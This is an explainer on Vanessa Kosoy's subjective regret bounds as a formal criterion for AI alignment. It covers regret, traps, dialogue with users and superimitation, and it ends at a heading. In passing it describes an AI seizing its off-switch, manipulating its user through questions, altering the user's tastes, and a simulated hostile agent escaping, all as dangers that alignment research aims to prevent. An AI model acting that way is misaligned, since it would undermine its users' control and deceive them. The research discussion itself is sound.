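# Subjective regret bounds as a formal definition of AI safety

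## Priors, regret, realizability and irreversible mistakes

A subjective regret bound is a proposed mathematical definition of a safe AI. It requires the AI to have low regret, meaning that it does nearly as well as the best policy its user could have chosen, judged by the user's own beliefs and values. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, put it forward as "the natural formal criterion for alignment", or at least the main one. The question is whether this definition of safety is adequate.

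The idea of regret is much older than its use in defining AI safety. It comes from the theory of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting, and the proposal inherits that theory's strengths and limitations.

### Policies, discounting and regret

An agent and an environment take turns without end. On each turn, the agent picks an action from a finite list and the environment returns an observation. The history is the record of all actions and observations so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or a probability for each action, for every possible history. An environment is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation for every history and action. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) still sets up the problem in these terms. A policy does not specify how the agent works inside, so a lookup table and a neural network that act alike after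 every history have the same policy.

Each step also brings a reward between 0 and 1. The reward need not be a signal that someone sends to the agent; any formally specified function of the history will do. Since the interaction never ends, the plain sum of rewards could be infinite for excellent and mediocre policies alike. Theorists therefore discount, which means that they multiply a reward n steps ahead by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, also multiplies the whole sum by 1 − γ:

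U = (1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

An agent that earns 1 at every step then has a utility of 1, an agent that earns nothing has a utility of 0, and every other agent has a utility in between.

The discount factor γ sets how far ahead the agent plans. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), measures this with an effective horizon, the number of steps that carry all but a small share of the total weight. The first 459 steps carry 99% of the weight at γ = 0.99, and the first 4,603 do at γ = 0.999. As γ goes to 1, the share carried by any fixed number of initial steps goes to zero. Most of the guarantees that matter here concern this long-planning limit. They show that the loss from an initial learning period becomes negligible, but they do not by themselves show how long the learning takes.

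Now suppose that the environment is some known h. Write V(h, γ) for the highest expected utility that any policy can reach in it, and EU(π, h, γ) for what the agent's policy π actually gets. The regret of π in h is the difference:

Regret = V(h, γ) − EU(π, h, γ)

The comparison is harsh because the reference policy is chosen with full knowledge of the environment, which the agent usually lacks at the first step. A regret bound is a proven upper limit on the difference. Much of the literature leaves utility unscaled and requires "sublinear" regret, meaning that the total shortfall grows more slowly than the number of steps. When utility is scaled from 0 to 1, this corresponds to regret going to 0 as γ goes to 1.

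An agent that does not know its environment can start from a list of hypotheses, each of them a complete environment, and a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability. Bayesian regret is the average of the regrets under that prior:

Bayesian regret = E[V(h, γ)] − E[EU(π, h, γ)], with h drawn from the prior

The first term does not depend on what the agent does, so the policy with the smallest Bayesian regret is also the one with the highest expected utility averaged over the prior. This is the Bayes-optimal policy, and one always exists in the settings considered here. Whether its regret is small in absolute terms depends on the prior.

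A prior is learnable if the agent can bring its Bayesian regret to 0 in the long-planning limit, possibly using a different policy for each γ. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an introduction to this theory, states that if there are countably many hypotheses and each has positive probability, Bayesian regret goes to 0 exactly when regret goes to 0 under every hypothesis. One direction follows from Bayesian regret being an average over hypotheses. Since regret is never negative, a hypothesis with a prior probability of 1/100 can have at most 100 times the average regret, so its regret vanishes if the average does. For a learnable prior of this kind, the Bayes-optimal policies have regret that goes to 0 under every hypothesis.

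### A mistake that can be undone

An agent can play two slot machines, A and B. On each pull, one pays 1 with probability 0.8 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.2; otherwise they pay nothing. The agent knows these probabilities but not which machine is which, and its prior assigns probability 0.5 to each possibility. An agent that knew which machine was better would always pull that one, for an expected utility of 0.8.

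The agent can run a trial. It pulls A 25 times. If 13 or more of those pulls pay, it stays with A for good, and otherwise it moves to B for good. When B is the better machine, each trial pull costs 0.6 in expectation; when A is better, the trial costs nothing. There is also a chance of about 1 in 2,700 that the trial points to the wrong machine. Putting these together gives the Bayesian regret:

| Discount factor γ | Weight of the 25 trial pulls | Bayesian regret |
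|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 22% | 0.067 |
| 0.999 | 2.5% | 0.0076 |
| 0.9999 | 0.25% | 0.00097 |

The trial is the same in each row, but it matters less to an agent with a longer future. With exactly 25 pulls, the regret never reaches 0, because the small chance of settling on the wrong machine leaves about 0.0002 however patient the agent is. The regret does tend to 0 if the trial gets longer as γ rises, but slowly enough that its share of the total weight also tends to 0. This is why the definition of learnability allows a different policy for each γ.

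A bandit is an environment in which the next observation depends only on the current action, and the standard example is a slot machine. Any set of bandits is learnable because the agent can mostly repeat the action with the best average so far while trying the others less and less often. The result extends to environments with a finite number of hidden states, as long as they are communicating, meaning that from any state some policy leads to any other. In these environments, the agent can recover from a wrong move. Kosoy puts the resulting loss at roughly 1 − γ times a number that describes how bad a non-fatal error can be in that environment. This number stays bounded as 1 − γ approaches zero, so the loss approaches zero too.

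### Two buttons

A regret bound can be impossible when a choice is permanent. For example, an agent might have to press one of two buttons on its first move. One leads to Heaven, where every reward from then on is 1, and the other leads to Hell, where every reward is 0. The button to Heaven is A in world X and B in world Y, and the agent can't observe anything before pressing that would tell it which world it is in. Kosoy uses a pair of environments like this in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a survey of open problems, to show why a bound can be impossible. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call it the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025).

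Any policy comes down to a single number here, the probability p of pressing A. In world X the agent expects p where it could have had 1, so its regret is 1 − p. In world Y its regret is p. The two always add up to 1, which means that every policy has a regret of at least 1/2 in one of the worlds. With equal odds on X and Y, the Bayesian regret is

½(1 − p) + ½p = ½

for every p. The discount factor has dropped out, so planning further ahead does not help. If the agent could press again at every step, a wrong first press would cost it only 1 − γ, or 0.01 at γ = 0.99, and it would never make the mistake again. An agent in Hell has learned the same lesson. It knows exactly which world it is in and has no use for the knowledge.

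A prior that favors one world lowers the Bayesian regret, but only certainty brings it to 0. If the prior gives world X a probability of 0.9, the best policy presses A and has a Bayesian regret of 0.1. A Bayes-optimal policy exists whatever the prior. At equal odds, every policy is Bayes-optimal and has a Bayesian regret of 1/2. Theorists disagree about what to demand of an agent in such a case.

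The wrong button is an example of a trap, an action or state that causes a permanent loss of value. Kosoy defines this precisely for environments with finitely many states. An action is a trap if the highest utility the agent can still reach after taking it is lower, in the limit as γ goes to 1, than after some other available action. An inescapable state that the agent could never have avoided therefore does not make any action a trap, however bad it is, because no other choice would have preserved more utility.

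Whether a prior contains traps also depends on how it is divided into hypotheses. Suppose we replace the worlds X and Y with a single world in which a fair coin, flipped after the agent presses a button, decides which button was the good one. The agent still has an even chance of Heaven or Hell. But now even a policy that knows the world perfectly can expect only 1/2, so neither button is a trap and the regret is 0. The only change is that the uncertainty is now in the world instead of in the agent's beliefs. A regret figure therefore means little unless we know which hypotheses it was calculated with.

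A trap does not always make a prior unlearnable. Suppose the panel has a sign that identifies the buttons, and the agent can spend its first step reading it. The trap is still there, but the regret falls to 1 − γ, the loss from one step without reward. The original case is unlearnable because the agent has no safe way to identify the buttons.

According to Plaut and colleagues, nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that an agent can recover from any error. Some results assume a communicating environment. Others return the agent to the start at intervals, or compare it with the best policy only from the agent's current state. By that last measure, an agent in Hell counts as a success, since all actions there are equally good. Kosoy points out that algorithms that achieve low regret in this sense, over a broad enough class of environments, eventually enter every trap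 they encounter because they keep exploring at random. Many such algorithms also rely on optimism, which means treating an untested action as promising until experience shows otherwise. Plaut (2025) objects in *Learning When Not to Learn* that optimism only makes sense if later gains can make up for early mistakes.

These assumptions are harmless in a simulator or a board game. They are much harder to defend for surgery or for a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. They are even less suitable for a definition of safety, because a regret bound that holds only where there are no traps would leave out some of the main things people fear from advanced AI. Kosoy counts attacks on the user, corruption of the reward channel, and harmful self-modification among the traps.

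### When none of the hypotheses is true

So far, one of the agent's hypotheses has always been exactly right. Theorists call such a setting realizable. For example, if the slot machines really do pay at fixed rates of 0.8 and 0.2, the prior contains the truth and the figures in the table hold. If no hypothesis in the prior describes the true environment exactly, the setting is unrealizable, or misspecified, and the figures are not guaranteed to hold.

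*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* shows how badly an agent can do when its environment is outside its prior. In a version of the paper's example where the observation is a light, the agent has a better action that always earns 1 and a worse one that always earns 0, and the light shows red or green after each action. Every hypothesis in the prior is a bandit, so each colour is drawn independently, with odds that depend only on the action. Suppose the agent takes the worse action as long as the light runs red, green, red, green, and switches to the better action forever once the pattern breaks. In any bandit the pattern breaks quickly, so the agent takes the worse action fewer than three times on average, and its regret goes to 0 under every hypothesis in its prior. But if the light keeps alternating, the agent takes the worse action forever and has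 a regret of 1.

This policy is contrived, and a Bayes-optimal agent would not follow it, since the same action is better whatever the light does. But a regret bound is supposed to be the guarantee, and it does not rule this policy out. A larger set of hypotheses does not solve the problem. If the prior covers every communicating environment with finitely many states, it includes the alternating light but not one that turns green exactly at the square-free numbers (those not divisible by any square above 1), and a policy can fail on that sequence instead. The sequence is wildly improbable only under the agent's hypotheses. It is perfectly regular, so a real environment might well produce it.

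An agent that is smaller than its world can rarely avoid these problems by having a prior that includes the real world. The agent is part of that world, along with other computers and people, and it cannot hold a complete model of something larger than itself. Computation is a tighter limit than storage. To plan well under a hypothesis, an agent has to work out a nearly optimal policy for it, which in practice usually means being able to simulate it. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* argues that the hypotheses an agent has enough computing power to use are therefore simpler than the agent, while the world around it is not.

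Self-reference causes problems even when resources are unlimited. An agent with a perfect model of the world could predict its own next action and adopt the policy of doing the opposite, which would make the model wrong. Two agents that model each other have a similar problem. If Alice simulates Bob while Bob simulates Alice, the simulation never ends. Game theorists call this the "grain of truth" problem because neither agent's prior gives any weight to the other's actual policy.

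Some weaker guarantees do not need a true hypothesis. In the agnostic setting, the learner only has to do about as well as the best member of a given class. This theory is well developed for classification and online prediction, but much less so for reinforcement learning, where it is still growing. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) studies a learner that tries to match the best policy in a class that may contain no optimal policy. When the learner can query a simulator from any state, a single number computed from the class, the spanning capacity, determines how much data the worst case requires. When the learner has to play every attempt from the beginning, a small spanning capacity is no longer enough to guarantee efficient learning. Li's learner can repeat these attempts, and each has finite length, so no mistake has effects beyond the attempt in which it is made.

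## The proposal to define alignment by regret against the user's beliefs

An ordinary regret bound can't show that any AI is safe for the two-button panel, because every policy has high regret in one of the two worlds. People choosing an AI for such a world still need a way to tell a good policy from a bad one.

Kosoy's answer to the problem of traps depends on what the regret bound is for. Theorists want regret bounds partly to explain why intelligent agents do well in the actual world, not just on average over possible worlds. Kosoy suggests that real agents may succeed because they start with fairly safe habits, as people do from instinct and from what others have taught them. Theorists also want to know how much data an agent needs to learn something. For this, Kosoy suggests dividing the same prior into different hypotheses, so that only the differences an agent can discover count as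 something to learn. A regret bound can also certify that an agent is safe, and for this Kosoy's solution is to "require a subjective regret bound instead".

A subjective regret bound compares the AI's policy with the best policy that the user's own knowledge allows, rather than with one that knows the true world. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* argues for this criterion with the example of a user who is about to switch on one of several AIs and has only a utility function and some beliefs about how the world works to guide the choice. A rational user would pick the AI with the highest expected utility under those beliefs.

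### The definition

Kosoy states the criterion in words. In the long-planning limit, the AI has to converge to "achieving optimal expected user!utility with respect to the knowledge state of the user", where "user!utility" is shorthand for utility as the user defines it. To turn this into a formula, let b stand for the user's beliefs, and let EU(π, b, γ) be the expected value of the user's utility under those beliefs if the AI follows policy π. Then

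Subjective regret = max over π′ of EU(π′, b, γ) − EU(π, b, γ)

and the criterion is that this difference goes to 0 as γ goes to 1. The formula only transcribes Kosoy's sentence, which does not say how fast the AI has to converge.

The definition resembles Bayesian regret, but it takes the maximum after averaging over worlds instead of before. Suppose a user gives each of the two button worlds a probability of 1/2. For Bayesian regret, we find the best policy in each world and then average the results, which gives 1. For subjective regret, we find the single policy with the best average across both worlds, which can expect at most 1/2. The difference is the amount the user would gain by learning the truth before the first move, and only Bayesian regret counts it as a shortfall.

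Traps can't make the criterion impossible to meet, because some policy always has the highest expected utility under the user's beliefs, and that policy has a subjective regret of 0. The definition effectively treats the user's uncertainty as part of the world, as in the coin-flip version of the example. The difficulty is now that the AI does not start out knowing what the user believes.

### The two buttons again

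For the user at even odds, pressing either button has an expected utility of 1/2. No policy does better, so pressing either button has a subjective regret of 0. An AI that presses the button leading to Hell is still aligned by this definition, because it made the best choice available given the user's information and the bad outcome was due to luck.

The definition is harder to accept when the user is wrong. Suppose the user assigns probability 0.9 to world X, where A is the good button, while the AI's prior assigns it 0.2. The true world is Y, where B is the good button.

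| How we measure regret | Pressing A | Pressing B |
|---|---|---|
| Against the true world | 1 | 0 |
| Averaged over the AI's own prior | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Against the user's beliefs | 0 | 0.8 |

An AI that trusted its own prior would press B and reach Heaven. Only the bottom row counts against it, and that is also the only row the user can use to choose an AI. Nobody can work out the top row without knowing which world is real, and the middle row reassures only someone who already trusts the AI's prior. Before anyone presses a button, the user can't tell an AI with unusually good beliefs from one with unusually bad ones.

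*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* argues that an AI that starts from its user's beliefs can still come to know more than the user, because it can gather evidence that the user does not have. Suppose the panel has its sign again, but only the AI can get close enough to read it. If the user believes that the sign is truthful, the best policy under the user's beliefs is to spend one step reading it and then press whichever button it names. That policy has an expected utility of γ, or 0.99 when γ = 0.99. Pressing A without reading the sign, as the user would have done, has an expected utility of 0.9 and therefore a subjective regret of 0.09. The criterion requires the AI to read the sign and, in world Y, to press the button that the user thought was wrong.

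The AI therefore takes from the user mainly a view of what counts as evidence for what. That view can also be wrong. If the user were certain that the sign was always wrong, an AI with zero subjective regret would read it and press the other button.

The criterion does not mention off-switches, deception or any other specific danger. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes how it is supposed to cover them. An AI that seized control of its own off-switch would do badly by its objective, so a proof that the AI will do well by its objective implies that it won't seize the switch. Byrnes is skeptical of this indirect argument and thinks researchers should tackle such problems directly. The logic is valid, but it requires a user whose beliefs and values count the seizure as a serious loss, and an AI that has learned this about the user.

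### Learning the user's beliefs by asking

Kosoy's original plan for teaching the AI what the user believes is Dialogic Reinforcement Learning, in which the AI asks the user questions in a formal language. The language must be able to describe the world as the AI encounters it, including its actions, observations and rewards. It must also cover the question interface and anything that might manipulate the user or make the user's answers unreliable. The AI might ask for the probability of a statement or the expected value of some quantity. On the two-button panel, it would only need to ask for the probability that A leads to Heaven. But a question about a new technology could require pages of formulas that no user could read.

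The AI therefore attaches an annotation that explains in ordinary language what the question means. The annotation must also convince the user that this translation is accurate. The user can reject the annotation, or accept it and answer the question. The two gradually build a shared language, because the AI can use concepts the user has accepted to define more complicated ones. The AI can also define a concept by examples, as long as it generalizes from them using a class of functions too restricted to contain a hidden agent.

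An AI that searches hard enough for an effective question may find one that manipulates the user. Kosoy's main precaution is quantilization, which here means picking at random from the better questions instead of always asking the one with the highest score. This assumes that finding a useful question takes much less optimization than finding a malicious one. To guard against misleading annotations, the AI also has to write an argument against its own translation for the user to consider. In its other actions, the AI starts with a baseline policy, such as doing nothing or imitating a human, and departs from it only as it learns what is safe.

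Real users do not have a complete and consistent set of probabilities. If two answers contradict each other, the AI explains the contradiction and asks the user to resolve it. If the user changes an answer, the AI uses the later one, though the definition itself has to change to handle users whose beliefs shift unpredictably. The user may also decline to answer. For this case, Kosoy proposes either assuming that the questions the user can answer are sufficient, or weakening the bound so that the reference policy knows only the answers the AI could have obtained. The weaker bound is more realistic, but it makes the standard depend on how much the user can say, so a completely uninformed AI could meet it if the user never answered anything.

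The AI can predict many of the user's answers from earlier ones and put off the hardest questions, so it doesn't need to ask about everything. Just before it must take an irreversible step, it asks the user for a committed answer and describes the best trade-offs available under each possible reply. It waits until then because more time to think may improve the answer, but an outside danger can limit how long it waits. On the two-button panel, this would mean asking just before the press. The user can still change a committed answer later, but the AI can then promise only the best recovery from any mistakes it has already made, rather than the best overall result.

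Users can also ask questions. The AI translates the user's question into the formal language, gives arguments for and against the translation, and answers if the user accepts it. Some answers might require a formal proof that the AI fails to find, and others might be harmful to hear. For example, a detailed description of a possible future could contain material that manipulates the user. Kosoy suggests keeping the answers short, or designing the AI's prior so that the AI can recognize the danger and either refuse to answer or leave out the harmful part.

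A later variant adds an emergency stop. The AI's prior gives a small probability to a "universe W", in which all of its other assumptions are wrong and shutting down is far better than anything else. The prior also assumes that the user understands the question "W?" without annotation. The AI shuts down as soon as it assigns a high enough probability that the user would answer yes if asked at some future time when nothing has corrupted the answer. Patterns in the world that contradict the AI's built-in assumptions also make W more probable. Kosoy presents this as extra protection for a system that is already close to safe, because a user might recognize the problem only after a catastrophe.

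The scheme has many parts, and Kosoy is not sure that they can all follow from one simple principle. Most come from an assumption about the user. The scheme chooses questions at random because users can be manipulated, and it uses committed answers because users have only partial access to their own beliefs. Proving that the scheme works would require a precise version of each assumption.

### A game with dangerous questions

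Kosoy also proposed a small mathematical model as a first step toward such a proof. It has a set of actions, a set of queries and a set of annotations that explain the queries. A world in this model gives each action a reward between 0 and 1 and labels each pair of a query and an annotation as good, bad or ugly. Because the label applies to the pair, the same query can be harmless with one annotation and disastrous with another.

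The user's beliefs are a probability distribution over these worlds. Call it h\*. The AI does not know h\*, but it has a prior over the distributions that h\* might be. On each round, the AI either takes an action, which earns the reward and ends the game, or asks an annotated query. Each query q stands for some quantity σ(q) that varies from world to world, such as the reward of action A. The result depends on the label:

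- A good query returns the user's expected value for that quantity, E[σ(q)] under h\*.
- A bad query returns nothing, and the game continues.
- An ugly query ends the game with a reward of 0.

The aim is to come close to the best expected reward, as judged by h\*, while making few queries. The AI's performance is averaged over the users its prior allows. Probabilities therefore enter the model in two places: the user's beliefs, which determine how good each action is, and the AI's prior over what those beliefs might be.

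Suppose there are two actions, A and B, and two possible users. One user expects a reward of 0.9 from A and 0.1 from B, and the other expects the reverse. The AI's prior gives each user a probability of 1/2. If the AI acts without asking, its expected reward is 0.5 instead of the 0.9 it could get if it knew which user it had, so its subjective regret averages 0.4. If it can safely ask what reward the user expects from A, it learns from the answer which user it has, and the regret falls to 0.

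Suppose each user believes that this query is ugly with probability r and good otherwise. An AI that asks and then acts on the answer can expect 0.9 × (1 − r), so its average regret is 0.9r. At r = 0.01, the regret is 0.009, and asking is well worth the risk. If r is above 4/9, the AI does better by guessing.

If the AI can only ask dangerous questions, it faces the two-button problem again. For each user, some action has zero subjective regret, but the AI can't safely find out which user it has. Ignorance about the world made an ordinary regret bound impossible, and ignorance about the user can make a subjective one impossible too. The criterion is useful only if the AI has a reasonably safe way to learn what its user believes.

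Kosoy presented the game as an unsolved research problem. The task is to find assumptions about the queries, labels and possible users that lead to interesting bounds, and to prove that some bounds cannot be achieved. Kosoy recommends starting with bounds that depend on the sizes of the various sets, then looking for more refined measures like the VC dimension, which measures how rich a class of hypotheses is in classification theory.

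### Whether the user's limits cap the AI

Another apparent weakness of the criterion is that a very capable AI might have to plan with a model of the world no more detailed than its user's. The standard is the best policy by the user's beliefs, and people's models of the world are crude because they can do only so much thinking. Such an AI would be safe largely because its abilities were limited, and it would be of little help against an AI without that limit.

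Kosoy replies that a user can have beliefs about computations without being able to carry them out. Suppose the user is confident that button A is the good one if a certain program prints 1, and button B if it prints 0. The program would take the user a million years to run by hand, so the user gives each output a probability of 1/2. The AI can run it in a second. Under the user's beliefs, the best policy is to run the program and press the button it indicates, for an expected utility close to 1. Pressing a button without running the program has an expected utility of only 1/2 and a subjective regret of about 1/2, so the criterion requires the AI to run the program even though the user can't.

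To make this precise, Kosoy lets the agent run arbitrary programs and observe their outputs, in addition to acting on the outside world. Kosoy first called this setup Turing reinforcement learning and later renamed such systems metacognitive agents, since "reinforcement learning" suggests a world without traps. The agent can usually recover from running a program, even when it can't recover from its actions in the world. If it survives long enough, it can therefore learn most facts about computations by trial and error, and use them to plan in a world where trial and error would be fatal.

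Metacognitive agents are also desirable for a practical reason, which is that finding a policy with zero subjective regret can be extremely hard. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that when there are traps, even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard with just a few deterministic hypotheses, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. A metacognitive agent would treat the planning problem as one more computation to learn about and come closer to the optimal policy as it learned. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy lists these agents among the main research areas of the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), the small group that works on this theory.

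The reply holds only if the assumption about programs is true. A program could do permanent damage by exploiting a hardware flaw or by simulating a hostile agent that then escapes. The user must also have some idea of which computations matter. If the user had no beliefs connecting the program to the buttons, the criterion would give the AI no reason to run it.

### From dialogue to superimitation

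Kosoy's April 2023 status report, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, keeps the user's beliefs as the standard. An AI meets the report's "Criterion A" for approximate alignment when it approximately optimizes the user's expected utility under the user's beliefs. This is nearly the same as having low subjective regret, except that the criterion no longer refers to the long-planning limit. Kosoy divides the criterion into axiological alignment, which concerns the utility function, and epistemic alignment, which concerns the beliefs.

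The second part matters because an AI with exactly the right values could still form a belief its user would never have endorsed, and act on it with catastrophic results. In an example from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, an AI might conclude that it is probably in a simulation, and then act to suit whoever is running it.

However, the alignment protocol that the report describes, which Kosoy calls Physicalist Superimitation, does not use the dialogue. Superimitating someone means pursuing their goals much more effectively than they do. For each hypothesis in its prior, the AI works out which agents exist, decides which one is its user, and infers that user's utility function from the user's policy. It discards any hypothesis that has no user or more than one. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility over its prior, using the utility function of each hypothesis's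 own user.

The AI could identify its user more easily if the two began in a room together, with the user reading everything the AI prints and the AI watching the user through a camera. No other agent would have such a close causal connection with the AI at the start. The AI superimitates only the user's past, so it gains nothing by making the user easier to please. Much of its advantage over the user comes from running more computations, as in the earlier reply about capability.

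In its simplest form, this procedure takes its values from the user and its beliefs from the AI's prior. The steps themselves do not ensure low subjective regret. For this version, Kosoy relies on a conjecture that two agents in the same universe will come to similar conclusions if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. Kosoy also describes an extension that infers the user's prior as well, then applies Nash bargaining to all the users the AI considers possible. Nash bargaining maximizes the product of the parties' gains over a fallback.

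The conjecture applies only to agents that use a theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism. Such an agent describes the universe by the computations that take place in it, counts itself as one of them, and gives its own viewpoint no special place. An ordinary agent might think it likely that someone is simulating its experiences, while the person beside it has no reason to agree. But an AI that watches its user closely can't be simulated convincingly without simulating the user too, so if both are physicalist agents, they should take the possibility about equally seriously. Kosoy acknowledges that a crude imitation of the user might be enough to fool the AI, and that it is unclear whether human users are physicalist agents.

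Even a small difference between the two priors can matter when there are traps. If the user gives world X a probability of 0.6 and the AI gives it 0.4, the AI presses B, and its subjective regret is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 however far ahead it plans. With the two slot machines, the same disagreement would affect only which machine the AI tried first, and the regret would go to 0 as γ went to 1. The size of the disagreement still limits the regret when there are traps. If, under every policy, the user and the AI differ by at most d in the probability they give to any event, then their expected utilities for a policy also differ by at most d. The policy that is best by the AI's beliefs therefore has a subjective regret of at most 2d. Kosoy thinks the mismatch is "perhaps not critically" important, but suggests that the protocol may have to make more use of the user's inferred prior.

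The original version of infra-Bayesian physicalism also restricts the values an agent can have. Its monotonicity requirement prevents the agent from treating the running of a computation as bad in itself. A user might well object to a simulation of someone in agony, but the AI would have ignored that objection. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* introduced definitions in 2025 that remove the requirement.

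Kosoy now works on the protocol under the name Computational Superimitation, and hopes that CORAL will eventually build a superintelligent AI based on it or a successor. Before that, Kosoy wants to develop the theory much further, connect its assumptions to physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology, and test them on scaled-down models. Kosoy supports a global moratorium that would also bind CORAL, but would go ahead without academic consensus if other projects were about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refused to pause.

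## Users whose beliefs and values change

Subjective regret compares an AI with the best policy under a single set of beliefs, b. A user who updates by Bayes' theorem still has a single set, because the original prior already fixes what the user will believe after any observation. But people also change their minds because of a mood, a stirring speech or a night's sleep. Suppose a user facing the two buttons gives world X a probability of 0.9 on Monday and 0.3 on Tuesday, having observed nothing in between. No single prior produces both probabilities. By Monday's beliefs, pressing A has a regret of 0 and pressing B has a regret of 0.8. By Tuesday's beliefs, pressing A has a regret of 0.4 and pressing B has a regret of 0.

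In Kosoy's dialogue scheme, the AI goes by the user's latest answer, but Kosoy judges each of the AI's actions by the beliefs and values the user has when the AI takes it. If the latest answer were also the standard of success, the AI could lower its regret by changing the user's mind. Always using the first answer would ignore everything the user works out later.

### A game between successive selves

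Economists have long studied people whose preferences change over time. *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* (2023) gives the example of Alice, who plans two weeks of choices but may want something different by the second week. If she departs from her plan, economists call her behavior dynamically inconsistent. They often treat first-week Alice and second-week Alice as opponents in a game and solve it backwards. They work out what second-week Alice will do in each situation, then what first-week Alice should do given that. *Liberal parentalism* (2021) applies this method to a child whose preferences change while growing up. In each period, the child predicts how later selves will react and chooses what is best by the child's current preferences.

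Kosoy extends the method from preferences to beliefs, and uses it to judge an AI:

1. Every possible history of actions and observations has its own player. This player is the user as they would be after that history, with the beliefs and reward function they would have then.
2. Each player chooses one thing, which is the AI's next action after that history.
3. A choice for every history is a policy, so the outcome of the whole game is a policy for the AI.
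4. A player's payoff is the expected utility of that policy, calculated with that player's reward function and beliefs, given that the history has occurred.

The beliefs in step 4 cover the outside world, the reward functions of all the players, and the way the user's own beliefs will develop. A user can therefore be unsure what they will think next year, or even what they value now.

A policy is an equilibrium if no player can get a result they prefer by changing only their own action. In most games, players who all want the same thing can still get stuck in a bad equilibrium because none of them can fix it alone. Kosoy points out that this can't happen between successive selves with the same reward function, because the equilibrium condition becomes the standard equation for an optimal policy. Selves who disagree may have several equilibria, especially in an endless interaction, where there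 is no last step to work back from. Kosoy's definition does not determine which of these equilibria applies.

The Bellman error, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, measures what a single action costs. Let Q(h, a) be the payoff to the player at history h if the AI takes action a now and follows the equilibrium from then on. If the AI takes action a, then

Bellman error at h = max over a′ of Q(h, a′) − Q(h, a)

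The first term is the player's equilibrium value, the most the player can get if every later player follows the equilibrium. Kosoy defines the AI's regret as the sum of the Bellman errors for only the players on the history that actually happens. An AI that follows the equilibrium has a regret of 0.

Kosoy calls a guarantee that this regret is low a "dynamically subjective" regret bound. It is also called the realizable misalignment bound, because it assumes that the AI's prior can describe the user accurately. Kosoy later criticized it for guaranteeing nothing when this assumption fails.

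### Altering tastes and skipping evidence

Two small cases show how the errors add up. Each has two steps, and only the final result matters, so we can ignore discounting.

In the first case, the user values A at 1 and B at 0. At the first step, the AI can leave the user alone or alter the user's tastes so that the user then values B at 1 and A at 0. At the second step, it supplies A or B. By backward induction, the AI supplies A to an unaltered user and B to an altered one. The first player therefore expects 1 if the AI leaves the user alone and 0 if it doesn't, so altering the user has an error of 1. Supplying B afterwards has an error of 0, because the user now wants B.

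In the second case, one of A and B is worth 1 to the user and the other is worth 0, but the user does not know which and considers both possibilities equally likely. At the first step, the AI can collect evidence that shows which one is worth 1, without losing any value. The user expects a value of 1 if the AI collects the evidence and 0.5 if it doesn't, so skipping it has an error of 0.5. If the AI skips it, A and B then have the same expected value, so choosing either has an error of 0.

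| What the AI does | Error at step 1 | Error at step 2 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves tastes alone, supplies A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alters tastes, supplies B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Alters tastes, supplies A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Collects the evidence, supplies the better option | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Skips the evidence, supplies either option | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the third row, the AI supplies A, which the first user wanted, but gets no credit for it at step 1. A Bellman error is calculated assuming equilibrium play from the next step on, so it doesn't count a later action that wrongs the user who exists by then. The sum can therefore be greater than 1, even though every payoff lies between 0 and 1.

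### When the extension agrees with subjective regret

According to Kosoy, the new regret equals ordinary subjective regret if the user's reward function stays the same and the user updates on the AI's observations by Bayes' theorem. Each Bellman error is then the best utility the user expected before the action minus the best the user expects after it. When we add up the errors, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the best utility the user expected at the start minus the utility the AI's policy achieves, which is subjective regret.

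The two also agree for a user who never updates, because the payoff in step 4 already conditions the user's beliefs on the history.

The terms cancel only if we average over observations with the user's own probabilities. For example, suppose the user gives world X a probability of 0.9 and trusts the sign on the panel, and the AI reads the sign but presses A whatever it says. At γ = 0.99, the AI's error is 0 if the sign names A and 0.99 if it names B. The user expects the sign to name B one time in ten, so the average error is 0.099, which is also the policy's subjective regret. If the AI's prior gives world X a probability of only 0.2, the sign names B eight times in ten under that prior, and the average error is 0.792. To average over the AI's prior, Kosoy therefore requires the prior to assume that the user is calibrated, meaning that what the user considers 90% likely happens 90% of the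 time. The extended definition does not include this requirement.

### Legitimate and illegitimate change

In both small cases, the user may end up asking for something they would not have asked for at the start. Kosoy calls the change "legitimate" if the user's beliefs about their reward function have improved, and "illegitimate" if the reward function itself has changed. The equilibrium policy encourages legitimate changes because the earlier user expects them to lead to choices that better serve their current values. It avoids illegitimate ones because the later user would pursue something else.

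This also gives the AI a way to decide how long to wait for the user to think. Suppose the user is 60% sure that A is the right choice but expects to be right 90% of the time after a week's thought. Acting now is worth 0.6, and waiting is worth 0.9 × (1 − d), where d is the chance that some outside disaster ruins everything in the meantime, so the AI should wait if d is below 1/3. Kosoy's earlier scheme needed a separate procedure for committed answers, but here the decision follows from the user's beliefs about their own future beliefs.

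The AI can sometimes predict a user's future beliefs instead of waiting for them. This is risky because a hostile AI might control the predicted future and write the user's answers itself. Kosoy argues that a user who knows about this danger will already trust those answers less, and that the AI will take this into account.

Kosoy was already suspicious of changes in values before this proposal. Stuart Armstrong's *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model* (2017) considers what to do about a person whose reward function varies. In a comment on it, Kosoy wrote that freezing the current reward "seems like the correct answer by definition", because an agent designing a successor would normally want the successor to share its present goals. The game is less rigid, because if the user's values change anyway, the AI serves the new values from then on.

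### Whether the line holds for moral growth

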